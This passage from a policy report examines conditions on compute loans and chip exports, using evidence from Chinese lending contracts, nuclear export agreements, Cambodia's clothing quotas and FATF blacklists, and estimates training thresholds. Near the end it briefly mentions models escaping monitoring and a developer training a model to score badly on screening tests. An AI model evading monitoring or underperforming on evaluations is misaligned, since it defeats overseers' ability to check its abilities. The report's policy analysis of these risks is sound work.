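A compute lender could be quasi-predatory in the same way. It might finance a data centre without checking whether the site had enough electricity or paying customers, because a government guarantee protected the loan. The borrower would then be in a weak position even if nobody had planned it.

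### What the contracts allow

For years both sides of the dispute were largely guessing, because few outsiders had seen a Chinese loan contract. *How China Lends*, by Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, collects 100 contracts that Chinese state lenders signed with 24 developing countries between 2000 and 2020, and compares them with 142 contracts between Cameroon and 28 other lenders.

None of the Chinese contracts openly promises the lender a port or mineral reserves if the borrower defaults, according to Devex's *How does China lend?*. Anna Gelpern, a Georgetown law professor, told Devex that the lenders' power came from a combination of clauses. The table lists the main ones.

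| Clause | How common | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | All contracts after 2014 | Usually bars the borrower from revealing the terms unless the law requires it |
| No joint debt relief | Nearly three-quarters | Keeps the loan out of group negotiations between the borrower and its creditor governments |
| Cross-default | All contracts with China's two main policy banks | Lets the lender demand full repayment if the borrower defaults on another lender |
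| Policy change | More than 90% | Lets the lender demand full repayment after a major change in law or policy |
| Stabilisation | 30% | Makes the borrower pay the costs of changes in its environmental and labour rules |
| Diplomatic break | All China Development Bank contracts | Lets the lender demand full repayment if the country ends diplomatic relations with China |

Some of these clauses are ordinary. Every commercial loan in the comparison group had a cross-default clause, though only about a tenth of the loans from multilateral lenders did. Policy-change clauses are also standard in commercial loans, where they protect a private bank from new regulations or sanctions. They are more threatening when the lender belongs to a government that may have a political quarrel with the borrower. But only two of the 142 other contracts had anything like the secrecy clauses.

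The diplomatic clause is hard to reconcile with China's stated policy of not interfering in other countries' affairs, because it would penalise a government that switched recognition to Taiwan. Four of the eight China Development Bank contracts in the sample also let the bank declare a default if the borrower harms the interests of a Chinese company or institution. Gelpern and colleagues did not study how often lenders use any of these powers. Some of the clauses would probably fail in a major foreign court, but a borrower might still change its behaviour to avoid testing them there.

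### Control over cash

If Chinese lenders don't rely on seizing ports, they need another way to protect risky loans. *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) examines 620 secured loans, worth about $420 billion, to public or publicly guaranteed borrowers in 57 countries from 2000 to 2021. Almost half of China's lending to such borrowers was secured, but the lenders rarely took land, equipment or infrastructure as collateral.

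Chinese lenders prefer cash as collateral. In a typical arrangement, a state company in the borrowing country sells oil or copper to a Chinese state company. The buyer pays into a bank account in China that the lender controls. The borrower may have to keep a minimum balance there, and if it misses a payment, the lender can take the money without going to court. Arrangements like this secured 79 percent of the lending by value. More than 60 percent of the secured lending relied on income unrelated to the project, so oil sales could secure a loan for a road.

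In 14 mostly low-income countries with detailed records, the balances in these accounts averaged more than 20 percent of what the government owed foreign lenders each year. The borrower keeps its port but loses the use of some of its export earnings, sometimes for many years. This is a real loss of control, though the accounts seem mainly intended to ensure that China is repaid.

Chips would make poor collateral because they lose value quickly, so a compute lender might also ask for a cash account into which a data centre's foreign customers would pay their fees. The lender could then collect its money even if the government fell behind on repayments, but the account would not help it check whether anyone had tested a model before releasing it.

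A supplier could adapt the idea by having the data centre keep a deposit with a neutral bank, which would release it after an assessor had checked the year's tests. This would give the supplier a penalty that was easier to use than declaring a default. The deposit would have to be small, because it would tie up money in countries that may already have much of their foreign income in such accounts.

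### Does debt buy political support?

UN votes offer a rough test of influence. In *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018), Axel Dreher, Andreas Fuchs and colleagues studied Chinese finance in Africa from 2000 to 2013. They found that foreign policy, including how countries voted at the UN, was the main influence on who received aid on generous terms. Economic interests better explained who received China's more commercial loans, which are the most likely to leave a country heavily indebted. The study suggests that China rewards friendly countries, but it doesn't show that countries change their votes because they owe China money.

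There is stronger evidence that the United States has bought votes. *Does US aid buy UN General Assembly votes?* (2008), by Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele, covered 143 countries between 1973 and 2002 and found that American aid brought recipients' votes closer to those of the United States, mainly when it came as grants or general budget support. A government that wants to keep receiving gifts has a reason to please the donor every year, whereas one that has already spent a loan has less to gain from pleasing the lender unless it needs new money or more time to pay.

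Sri Lanka's recent decisions are also mixed evidence on whether debt gives the lender control. In August 2022, four months after it stopped paying its debts, it let a Chinese satellite-tracking ship dock at Hambantota despite India's objections. Yet in January 2024, before it had signed its final agreement with China's Export-Import Bank, it banned all foreign research ships for a year. India had pressed for restrictions. A small country with large debts to China could still turn away Chinese ships when a powerful neighbour wanted it to.

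Chellaney's four Southeast Asian examples are even harder to interpret. The governments in them also relied on China for trade, investment and diplomatic support, so a researcher cannot tell how much of their behaviour was due to debt.

### More repayments than new loans

China's position as a lender has changed since Chellaney wrote. The Lowy Institute's *From lead bilateral banker to chief debt collector* estimated that the world's poorest countries would pay China a record $22 billion in 2025. According to Radio Free Asia's *Developing nations face ‘tidal wave’ of debt repayments to China in 2025* (2025), all developing countries together were due to pay China about $35 billion that year, while its new lending had been only about $7 billion a year since 2023. The number of developing countries that paid China more than they received from it rose from 18 in 2012 to 60 in 2023.

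The Australian think tank attributes the change partly to grace periods, the early years of a loan in which the borrower does not have to repay principal. The grace periods on many of the loans from the mid-2010s ended in the early 2020s. Conversable Economist's *China's Belt and Road Initiative* (2026) summarises research by Sebastian Horn, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch that shows the same pattern. China's net lending to developing countries rose quickly from about 2010, dried up around 2019 and then turned into net repayments.

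*Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts $141 billion in Chinese loans and grants worldwide in 2023 and calls the supposed collapse a myth. The two accounts can both be right, because richer countries now receive most of the money. The share of China's lending that went to low-income and lower-middle-income countries fell from 88 percent in 2000 to 24 percent in 2023.

A lender that mostly collects repayments can still offer a struggling borrower more time, but it has less new money to withhold. A government that pays out more than it receives may decide it has less to lose by defaulting. In the earlier model, this lowers *L*, the value the recipient would lose through punishment. The Lowy Institute adds that China is under diplomatic pressure to reduce debts and domestic pressure to collect them, so the borrower has some bargaining power too.

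Debt relief could also support AI safety. Since the 1980s, creditors have reduced some countries' debts in return for spending on nature conservation. A lender could similarly give up $3 million of repayments a year as long as the borrower spent the money on an AI testing office. This would reward the borrower for complying, and the lender could end the arrangement without demanding the whole loan back.

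### Using a creditor's power for safety

The strongest evidence is for creditors using their power to get repaid. There is some evidence that they also use it for foreign policy, though aid seems to work better than debt for this purpose. The contracts contain much less that would improve a borrower's domestic regulation, and some clauses could discourage new rules.

Suppose a country builds a data centre with a Chinese loan and later passes a law requiring developers to test large models. A broad policy-change clause might let the lender demand its money back. If the contract also had a stabilisation clause that covered technology rules, the government might have to pay the costs of the law. The clauses in the study covered environmental and labour rules, but a cautious government would ask for a written exception for AI safety before signing.

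Cross-default creates a problem for Western lenders as well. The invented loan clause from the start of the report allows the lender to demand repayment if the borrower lets an untested model out. Depending on the wording of the borrower's other contracts, that could allow other lenders to demand their money too:

> Data-centre loan in default because of an untested model: $100 million
>
> Other loans with cross-default clauses: $1.5 billion

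The figures are invented. A threat this large might deter a breach, but a sensible lender would be reluctant to risk a national debt crisis over one missed test, and the borrower would know it. In the model, *L* would rise and the chance of punishment (*w*) would fall. A clause that only let the lender pause its next payment, without declaring a default, would be a smaller but more believable threat.

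### A 20-year loan for chips

Long infrastructure loans suit ports better than AI chips. One of the Hambantota loans, for $147 million of equipment and related work, ran for 20 years at 2 percent interest and required no repayment of principal for the first five. A compute loan of $100 million on the same terms would work like this:

> Years 1 to 5: $2 million of interest a year, no principal
>
> Still owed at the end of year 5: $100 million
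>
> Years 6 to 20: about $6.7 million of principal a year, plus interest

The large cloud companies have typically spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years in their accounts. Chips can run for longer, but newer ones do much more work for the same electricity. So the recipient could need to replace its chips just as it starts repaying the loan for them. If it borrowed another $100 million on the same terms every five years, its debts would build up.

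| End of year | Owed on chips it has replaced | Owed on current chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 10 | $67 million | $100 million | $167 million |
| 15 | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| 20 | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |

These totals are from just before each new purchase. From year 15, the recipient at that point owes $200 million but has only one ageing set of chips, and is about to borrow another $100 million. The debt is manageable if the data centre has earned enough to pay for its chips. If it has mostly provided free computing time to universities, taxpayers will have to cover the debt.

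Buildings, power lines and cooling systems last much longer than chips, so a 20-year loan can make sense for them. Suppose the original $100 million included $30 million for these and $70 million for chips. With a separate five-year loan for the chips, repaid in equal instalments, the recipient would owe only $30 million at the end of year 5. But it would pay about $16 million in the first year instead of $2 million. A finance minister facing an election in year 4 may prefer the longer loan.

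The recipient would also be weakest at the end of year 5, when it would owe the full amount on old chips and need money for new ones. The lender could then demand almost any new condition. That would be close to a debt trap, even if the lender had only copied the terms of its port loans. The lender could also lend defensively, financing the new chips to protect its first loan even if the recipient had ignored its testing duties.

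The loan contract should say whether the safety duties still apply after the chips are replaced. If they apply only to the original chips, a recipient could escape them by buying replacements from someone else. If they apply to the site, the first lender would still be setting rules for hardware it did not finance. A reasonable compromise might be for the duties to cover the site during the chip loan, and for both sides to renegotiate them when the recipient borrows for replacements. A recipient that rented cloud time instead would have no old chips to pay for.

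### Would a safety clause look like a trap?

People can treat a loan clause as a trap even when it isn't one. In 2018 Malaysia's finance minister said, "We don't want a situation like Sri Lanka", and described a Chinese takeover of a project after a missed payment. That was not what had happened at Sri Lanka's Hambantota port, but the story still affected how politicians talked about Chinese loans. An opposition party could make the same accusation about an American or European loan whose AI clause let foreign inspectors into a national data centre.

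The suspicion would be strongest if the clause was secret, used vague words such as "irresponsible AI" and let the lender take over the site. It would also be reasonable, because the lender could invoke such a clause in an unrelated political dispute. A supplier could avoid most of this suspicion by publishing the clause, listing the exact tests and using the same text for every recipient. The contract could also state that a failed test never gives the supplier ownership or control of the chips. The supplier's own AI companies should have no role in judging the results, since they might compete with the developers.

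Some governments would still object to any foreign inspection. An end date might reassure them, but if the clause ended when the borrower repaid the loan, the borrower could escape it by repaying early, as Chad did with the World Bank's conditions. After repayment, only the recipient's own law could require the testing to continue.

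## Have conditions on technology and market access worked better?

A lender has nothing left to withhold once the borrower repays the loan, but a supplier of technology, or a government that controls entry to a large market, may have something the recipient needs every year. Such conditions have a long record in nuclear exports, Cambodia's clothing trade and rules against money laundering.

### Nuclear exports

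American companies cannot sell reactors or nuclear fuel to a country until its government has a "123 agreement" with the United States. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets nine conditions for these agreements (Arms Control Association, 2026). The recipient must keep everything it receives out of weapons and other military uses, protect it from theft, and get American consent before enriching the uranium or passing it to anyone else. If the recipient explodes a nuclear device or breaks its inspection agreement, the United States can demand its exports back.

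The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the UN system, inspects the supplied material. These inspections have no end date, so a recipient cannot escape them by paying early.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent, and the same machines can produce both. Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, also has both civilian and military uses. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, a commitment now known as the "gold standard". Section 123 does not require this promise. Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal* calls it a policy choice by earlier administrations.

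The Emirates has kept its promise and now runs four reactors. A South Korean company built them, but the design included American technology, so American conditions applied to the sale. The Emirates' compliance is weak evidence that the condition changed anything, because the country had announced in 2008, before signing, that it would not enrich uranium. Few other countries have made the same commitment. Taiwan accepted a similar ban, but Vietnam, which had already chosen Russia and Japan to build its first reactors, agreed only to a non-binding statement in the preamble of its 2014 agreement.

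### Does civilian help spread weapons or restrain them?

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Civilian projects train engineers and make a later weapons programme cheaper. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, so the ambition may have led to some of the help rather than resulted from it.

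By contrast, Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that the United States used civilian nuclear exports to draw countries into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. Dependence on American supplies could also give Washington leverage later. In the mid-1970s it threatened to end civilian nuclear cooperation unless South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976, but it also relied on American troops for its defence, so nuclear supply was only part of the pressure.

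Fuhrmann and Gibbons could both be right, because the same exports can give a country the skills to build a weapon and a reason not to build one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the supplier sends and whether the recipient needs further supplies.

Whether conditions work also depends on who else is selling. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors and the enrichment and reprocessing technology that the United States would not provide. Nicholas Miller and Tristan Volpe, in *Abstinence or Tolerance* (2018), saw a similar risk in Saudi Arabia. If the United States insisted on a ban on enrichment, the Saudis might turn to Russia or China, and it would lose influence over their programme. Accepting enrichment, however, would make a Saudi bomb easier to build. Their later article, *The Rise of the Autocratic Nuclear Marketplace*, deals with the growing role of authoritarian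 exporters, above all Russia, in reactor sales.

### The Saudi agreement

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated for more than a decade, but the talks kept stalling because the Saudis refused to give up uranium enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol, a stricter form of IAEA inspection. Ordinary inspections cover sites where a government has nuclear material. Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s that a country could satisfy those inspectors while working on weapons elsewhere. The protocol, finalised in 1997, lets the IAEA visit related sites that hold no nuclear material and investigate signs of secret sites. According to the Arms Control Association, 144 countries have ratified an Additional Protocol.

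In July 2026 the two governments signed an agreement that contains neither condition. It will run for 30 years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*. The IAEA will inspect "covered sites" where the two countries work together, in place of the protocol. Inspectors can enter these sites with 24 hours' notice but apparently cannot demand access to an undeclared site. Congress had tried to protect the older standard with a law requiring the president to explain any new agreement that lacks the protocol. The administration sent its explanation in November 2025 and went ahead with the agreement.

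The agreement could also allow uranium enrichment. The two countries will spend two years studying whether it makes commercial sense, and can then agree to enrich uranium to 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after a further study. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) points out that the United States has never before supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study came out against it.

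President Trump then confused matters by writing that there would be "no enrichment of material" and that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel. The agreement's text doesn't rule out enrichment or mention the accords. The administration sent it to Congress on 24 August without the accords condition. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expects the agreement to take effect later in December, although the new Democratic majorities in Congress could make it harder to carry out.

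Saudi Arabia had good alternatives to American suppliers. Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies had all bid to build its first two reactors. American officials also wanted the business for their own country's companies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a White House statement from November 2025 that American companies would be the kingdom's "partners of choice".

The Arms Control Association doubts that Russia or China would have supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. Neither has done so, although both already cooperate with the country. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members have a legally non-binding agreement to ask for the Additional Protocol or a regional equivalent before selling such technology. Russia's state nuclear company also prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, so it has little reason to help a customer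 make its own. The United States may therefore have given up its conditions to compete with an offer that nobody had made. Giving them up may not bring reactor sales either. American officials expected orders from India after a 2008 agreement, but no American company has sold a reactor there since.

A concession to one country could spread to others. The United Arab Emirates' 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States lets the Emirates ask for new terms if Washington gives another country in the region a better deal. If a compute supplier dropped a testing clause for one rich customer, its other customers would probably ask for the same exemption.

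### Cambodia's clothing quotas

Rich countries used to limit how much clothing they imported from each developing country. Cambodia was outside this system until its exports grew from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly half a billion dollars in 1998. American textile companies then asked for limits, and American labour groups complained about conditions in the factories. The American and Cambodian governments addressed both issues in a single agreement.

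The 1999 *Cambodia Bilateral Textile Agreement* set a quota for each of the main types of clothing. Cambodia had to support a programme to improve working conditions, and the two governments met at least twice a year to agree on benchmarks. By 1 December each year, the United States decided whether the factories "substantially" complied with Cambodian labour law and international standards. If they did, the quotas for the following year would rise by 14 percent. The increase lasted one year unless the United States approved it again.

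The governments needed inspectors that both could trust. Cambodian civil servants earned about $28 a month, less than the $45 minimum wage in the factories they inspected, and often took bribes. *Combining Global and Local Forces* (Polaski, 2005) explains that the two sides therefore turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, which had never inspected private workplaces. The ILO hired eight Cambodians at good local salaries and put an experienced foreign director in charge. The team checked each factory against a 156-item list.

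The original plan had a serious flaw: a factory could opt out and still benefit from other factories' improvements, because the whole country earned the bonus. In 2001 the Cambodian government allowed only factories that had joined the programme to export under the quota. The ILO also decided to name any factory that had not fixed its problems by the second visit.

The United States awarded 9 percent for each of the years 2000, 2001 and 2002, then 12 percent and 18 percent. It had raised the maximum to 18 percent when the two countries renewed the agreement, according to the American trade office, USTR. The head of the manufacturers' association told The Cambodia Daily's *US Renews Cambodian Textile Pact With Cambodia* that 9 percent was "not a worthwhile increase" and that members had hoped for 30. The bonus was still worth far more than the inspections cost:

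> Exports under quota in 2002: $627 million
>
> 9% bonus: about $56 million of sales
>
> Inspections, including later extra funding: about $0.7 million a year

By mid-2004 inspectors had returned to 121 factories. About 69 percent had made at least a third of the recommended changes, though only 8 percent had made more than two-thirds. Factories were most willing to fix pay. Only seven had fixed none of their wage problems, compared with 43 for working hours and 30 for union rights. Every factory still had at least one safety problem.

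Employment in the industry rose from about 80,000 in 1998 to 220,000 at the end of 2004. Polaski also notes that exports of clothing outside the quotas quadrupled between 1999 and 2002, and thinks the better conditions attracted buyers. That may be partly true, since Nike had left Cambodia after a television report about child labour and returned once the ILO began publishing its findings. But quotas also encourage factories to make products that have no limit, so exports of those products would probably have grown faster anyway. Polaski was the State Department's senior official on international labour until 2002, so was partly judging the department's own work.

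### After the quotas

The global quota system ended on 31 December 2004, which removed the reward. Cambodia kept the inspections to protect its reputation with Western brands, and the government, the factories and foreign donors paid for them. Robertson (2020), in *Pioneering a New Approach to Improving Working Conditions in Developing Countries*, reports that Cambodia's clothing exports to the United States continued to rise in 2005. American limits on some Chinese and Vietnamese clothing may have helped for the next few years.

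The programme became weaker. In November 2006, factories pressured it into no longer naming them. Stanford Law School's *Monitoring in the Dark* describes how it came to resemble an ordinary auditing company, which gives confidential reports to factory owners and sells the reports to buyers.

In *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, Ang, Brown and colleagues studied 1,154 inspections from 2001 to 2008. While the programme still publicly named factories, average compliance rose from 82.5 percent on the first visit to 84.8 percent on the second. After the naming stopped, compliance barely changed between the first and second visits, from 88.3 to 88.4 percent, although this group included some different factories and started from a higher level. Compliance fell at factories without a buyer that cared about its reputation, but not to its original level. Ang and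 colleagues suggest that owners kept some changes because those changes had raised productivity or quality.

This evidence shows the effect of publicity better than the effect of quotas. The data include no inspections from 2003 or 2004, just before the quotas ended, so they can't show how much losing the bonus affected compliance. Factories that closed also dropped out of the data, and these may have been worse employers. The programme began naming factories again in 2013, and Robertson's *Lights On* found that compliance then improved.

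Conditions on market access have achieved less when they went against the government's own political interests. In 2020 the European Union withdrew tariff preferences from about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to it, after a crackdown on the opposition, unions and journalists. The government did not restore the opposition party that its courts had dissolved. Doing so could have threatened its hold on power, unlike paying overtime correctly.

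### Listing countries with weak financial rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a group of about 40 members, mostly governments, that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It cannot fine anyone. Experts from other governments and international organisations review each country's laws, visit it and write a report. FATF can then put the country on a public list. It has asked its members to restrict business with Iran and North Korea, but for most listed countries it only publishes the problems and monitors progress. Banks are supposed to impose the penalty by treating customers from those countries as riskier.

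Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks moved money away from blacklisted countries, and that blacklisting significantly increased the number of countries that had made terrorist financing a crime. The duty was clear, since a reviewer can read a law and see whether it meets the standard.

Other researchers accept that governments fear the lists but question how much harm the lists do. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) found little evidence that markets punish listed countries. Morse's estimate implied a fall of about 14 percent in what banks owed across borders, but missing data had reduced the sample to ten listed countries. With all 47 included, the fall is under 3 percent and could easily be due to chance. Banks already use commercial services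 that report on individual customers, and a list of countries adds little to what these services provide.

If the critics are right, governments changed their laws to avoid a loss that was mostly imaginary. The political scientist J. C. Sharman quotes an official who compared the threat of listing to "a gun to the head". Such a threat takes little effort from the supplier as long as governments believe it, but a government that is listed and suffers no harm will take it less seriously the next time.

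Practice has changed much less than law. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of companies that set up businesses for clients. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. The rich countries that wrote the standards were not enforcing them at home, and companies there, including in the United States, did worse than those in tax havens.

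FATF changed its reviews in 2013 to grade results separately from laws. In 2022 it reported that 76 percent of countries had adequate laws and regulations under its standards, up from 36 percent in 2012. About half of the 120 countries it had reviewed had suitable rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent applied them effectively.

Pakistan is one exception. It was on FATF's list of countries under increased monitoring from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 tasks to leave it, some of which required prosecutions as well as laws. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a Pakistani court jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of a banned militant group, for financing terrorism. His jailing was a real change, but FATF's members were watching the case closely.

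### How chips compare

The table compares the cases on four features that seem to have affected the results, and adds AI chips.

| | Who controls the supply | Who checks | What the recipient still needs later | How clear the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exports | A few exporting countries that compete for sales | IAEA inspectors | Fuel, parts and repairs | Clear for declared sites, harder for secret ones |
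| Cambodian clothing | One government set the quota | ILO inspectors | A new bonus each year until 2004, then orders from brands | Clear for wages, less so for union rights |
| FATF listing | No single supplier; thousands of banks decide | Experts from other governments | Normal treatment by foreign banks | Clear for laws, less so for results |
| AI chips | Very few chip makers, mostly under American export law | Nobody yet for model tests | Newer chips and software, or cloud time | Clear for reporting large training runs, less so for "safe" models |

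Chips are most like nuclear exports in who controls the supply, though Belfield's count of manufacturers suggests that control over chips is tighter for now. In both industries, Washington also has a say over foreign products that contain American technology. The Brazilian case shows how control can weaken when an ally wants the sale. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary on O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, warns that countries left out of the group O'Keefe proposes could develop their own chips and form a rival group.

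A reactor that runs on imported fuel can't enrich uranium, so an exporter can sell one and refuse to sell enrichment technology. Many AI chips, however, can both run a finished model and help train a new one. The closest equivalent to the gold standard would be a ban on large training runs, which few governments are likely to accept, judging by how few have accepted the nuclear version. A duty to test models would be much less restrictive, but it would need to apply beyond the data centre that the supplier financed. Otherwise, a developer could train an untested model somewhere else, much as a government can hide a centrifuge outside a "covered site".

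The Cambodian agreement is probably the better pattern for a poor country. Its bonus ended automatically unless the United States renewed it, whereas a borrower that breaches a loan condition goes unpunished if the lender does nothing. In the earlier model, automatic expiry raises *w*, the chance that a breach has a consequence. Officials could also award part of the maximum bonus instead of all or none of it.

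A compute supplier could copy this with cloud time. Suppose it gave a country the use of 1,000 H100 chips and added 10 percent after each year in which developers had tested their models:

> Bonus: 100 chips for a year
>
> At 40% of top speed: about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The bonus alone would be enough to train a model above Trager and colleagues' threshold for requiring a licence. Unlike extra clothing quotas, which did not make factories more dangerous, extra compute could give developers more to test. The supplier could avoid this by offering the bonus as time for running existing models, or as money for the regulator. The supplier would also need a version of Cambodia's 2001 rule, so that a developer who refused testing could not share the bonus that others had earned.

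Cambodian factories had another reason to cooperate, because their buyers, including Nike and Gap, feared bad publicity. Few people buying an AI service in Nairobi or Jakarta ask whether anyone has tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. Foreign companies and governments could create some demand for such tests by asking for reports before signing contracts.

A list of countries with weak AI oversight would be easy to publish. It could also have more effect than FATF's lists, because the American government can refuse a chip licence without relying on banks to act. But the penalty would fall on every company in the country, including those that had tested their models. Governments would also have the same incentive as under FATF's lists to pass a law and do nothing more. To be useful, the list would have to grade countries on how many large training runs their regulators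 had found and how many of those models they had tested, as FATF now grades results.

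## Which AI risks could conditions on a recipient's compute reduce?

Few recipients in developing countries have enough chips for a large training run, so most regulators there would find none. A dangerous model could still reach their data centres as a free download. Much of the harm that AI does inside poorer countries comes instead from ordinary systems that work badly or that officials misuse. Each of these problems calls for a different duty, which should not always fall on the recipient of the compute.

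### Training a dangerous model locally

An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. For a thousand of them, running all year:

> 1,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

At that rate, a developer would take about eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which Belfield would require developers to report a training run. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach three proposed thresholds.

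| H100s or equivalent | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 3,000 | 10 days | 3 months | 2.6 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 38,000 | 18 hours | 8 days | 2.5 months |

Two of these sizes match real plans. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, planned to install about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, and 12,000 across five African countries within a few years. India's government said the same year its subsidised pool had passed 38,000 GPUs. But the Indian pool belongs to several companies and mixes different kinds of chips, so no developer could use all of it for one model. Cassava's 12,000 chips would also be hard to combine, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly and work best in one place.

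Most developers in poorer countries have far less computing power. A 2025 Brookings essay cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African online platform, in which only 1 percent had GPUs on their own premises and 4 percent paid for them in the cloud. The rest used ordinary laptops or free online tools. A testing requirement that began at 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore apply to a few large sites, mainly in countries like India, and to almost nobody in a low-income country.

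### Why a fixed threshold ages

That threshold is already too high to catch many leading models. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the models it released in 2026. Some of the models trained below that level were among the most capable in the world at the time. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. A few days before Kaplan's report, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had associated leading models with about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

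Even developers have trouble predicting how much compute they will use. In early 2025 Anthropic told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that its Sonnet 3.7 model was trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations but that future models would be "much bigger" (Willison, 2025). More than a year later, most of the company's models were still below that level.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Kaplan's figures bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones could become dangerous sooner. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that a leading model might have needed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that better methods have since cut the requirement to a third. Matching it would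 then take 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about eight years on 1,000 H100s.

Those eight years will shrink as methods improve further. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many different tests on a single scale, which let them estimate how quickly developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Their estimate is about sixfold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need much less by the middle of a five-year chip loan:

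| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 13 days |

A university lab in Nairobi could probably do less than the table suggests, since leading companies keep many of their methods secret. But even at half this speed, a contract that fixed the threshold for 20 years would become useless long before the last repayment.

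A threshold can also miss later training. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to improve its coding and scientific reasoning. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The differences are approximate because the tests were not run in the same way. Still, a developer could start with someone else's pretrained model and improve it considerably without coming near the threshold. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

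The parties could lower the threshold every year, but this would make it apply to more small developers. Sacks objected to a proposed American threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations because the cost would fall on smaller companies and help their richer rivals. A lab with 1,000 H100s could reach that threshold in under ten months while training a model far weaker than the best free ones.

The model's abilities might be a better trigger. The developer would run a cheap set of general tests on each new model, and would have to run the expensive tests for dangerous abilities only if the model scored higher than any model already available to download. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic suggests a similar change for leading companies, which would be judged partly on what their finished models can do and on how well those models can escape monitoring. The main risk with a small developer is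 that it could deliberately train a model to score badly on the cheap tests.

### Running and altering downloaded models

The best free, open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each major open-weight release's lag from the date a closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

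The gap may be wider in practice. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. If so, an assessor who relied on public tests could overestimate a model's abilities.

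Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, another name for its weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. If an operator stores each one in half a byte, a common way to save memory:

> 3 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,500 gigabytes
>
> 1,500 ÷ 80 gigabytes per H100 ≈ 19 chips

The operator also needs some working memory, so three machines with eight chips each would be a reasonable minimum. A centre with 1,000 chips could run about 40 copies, each serving many users at once. Better software will increase the number of copies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold.

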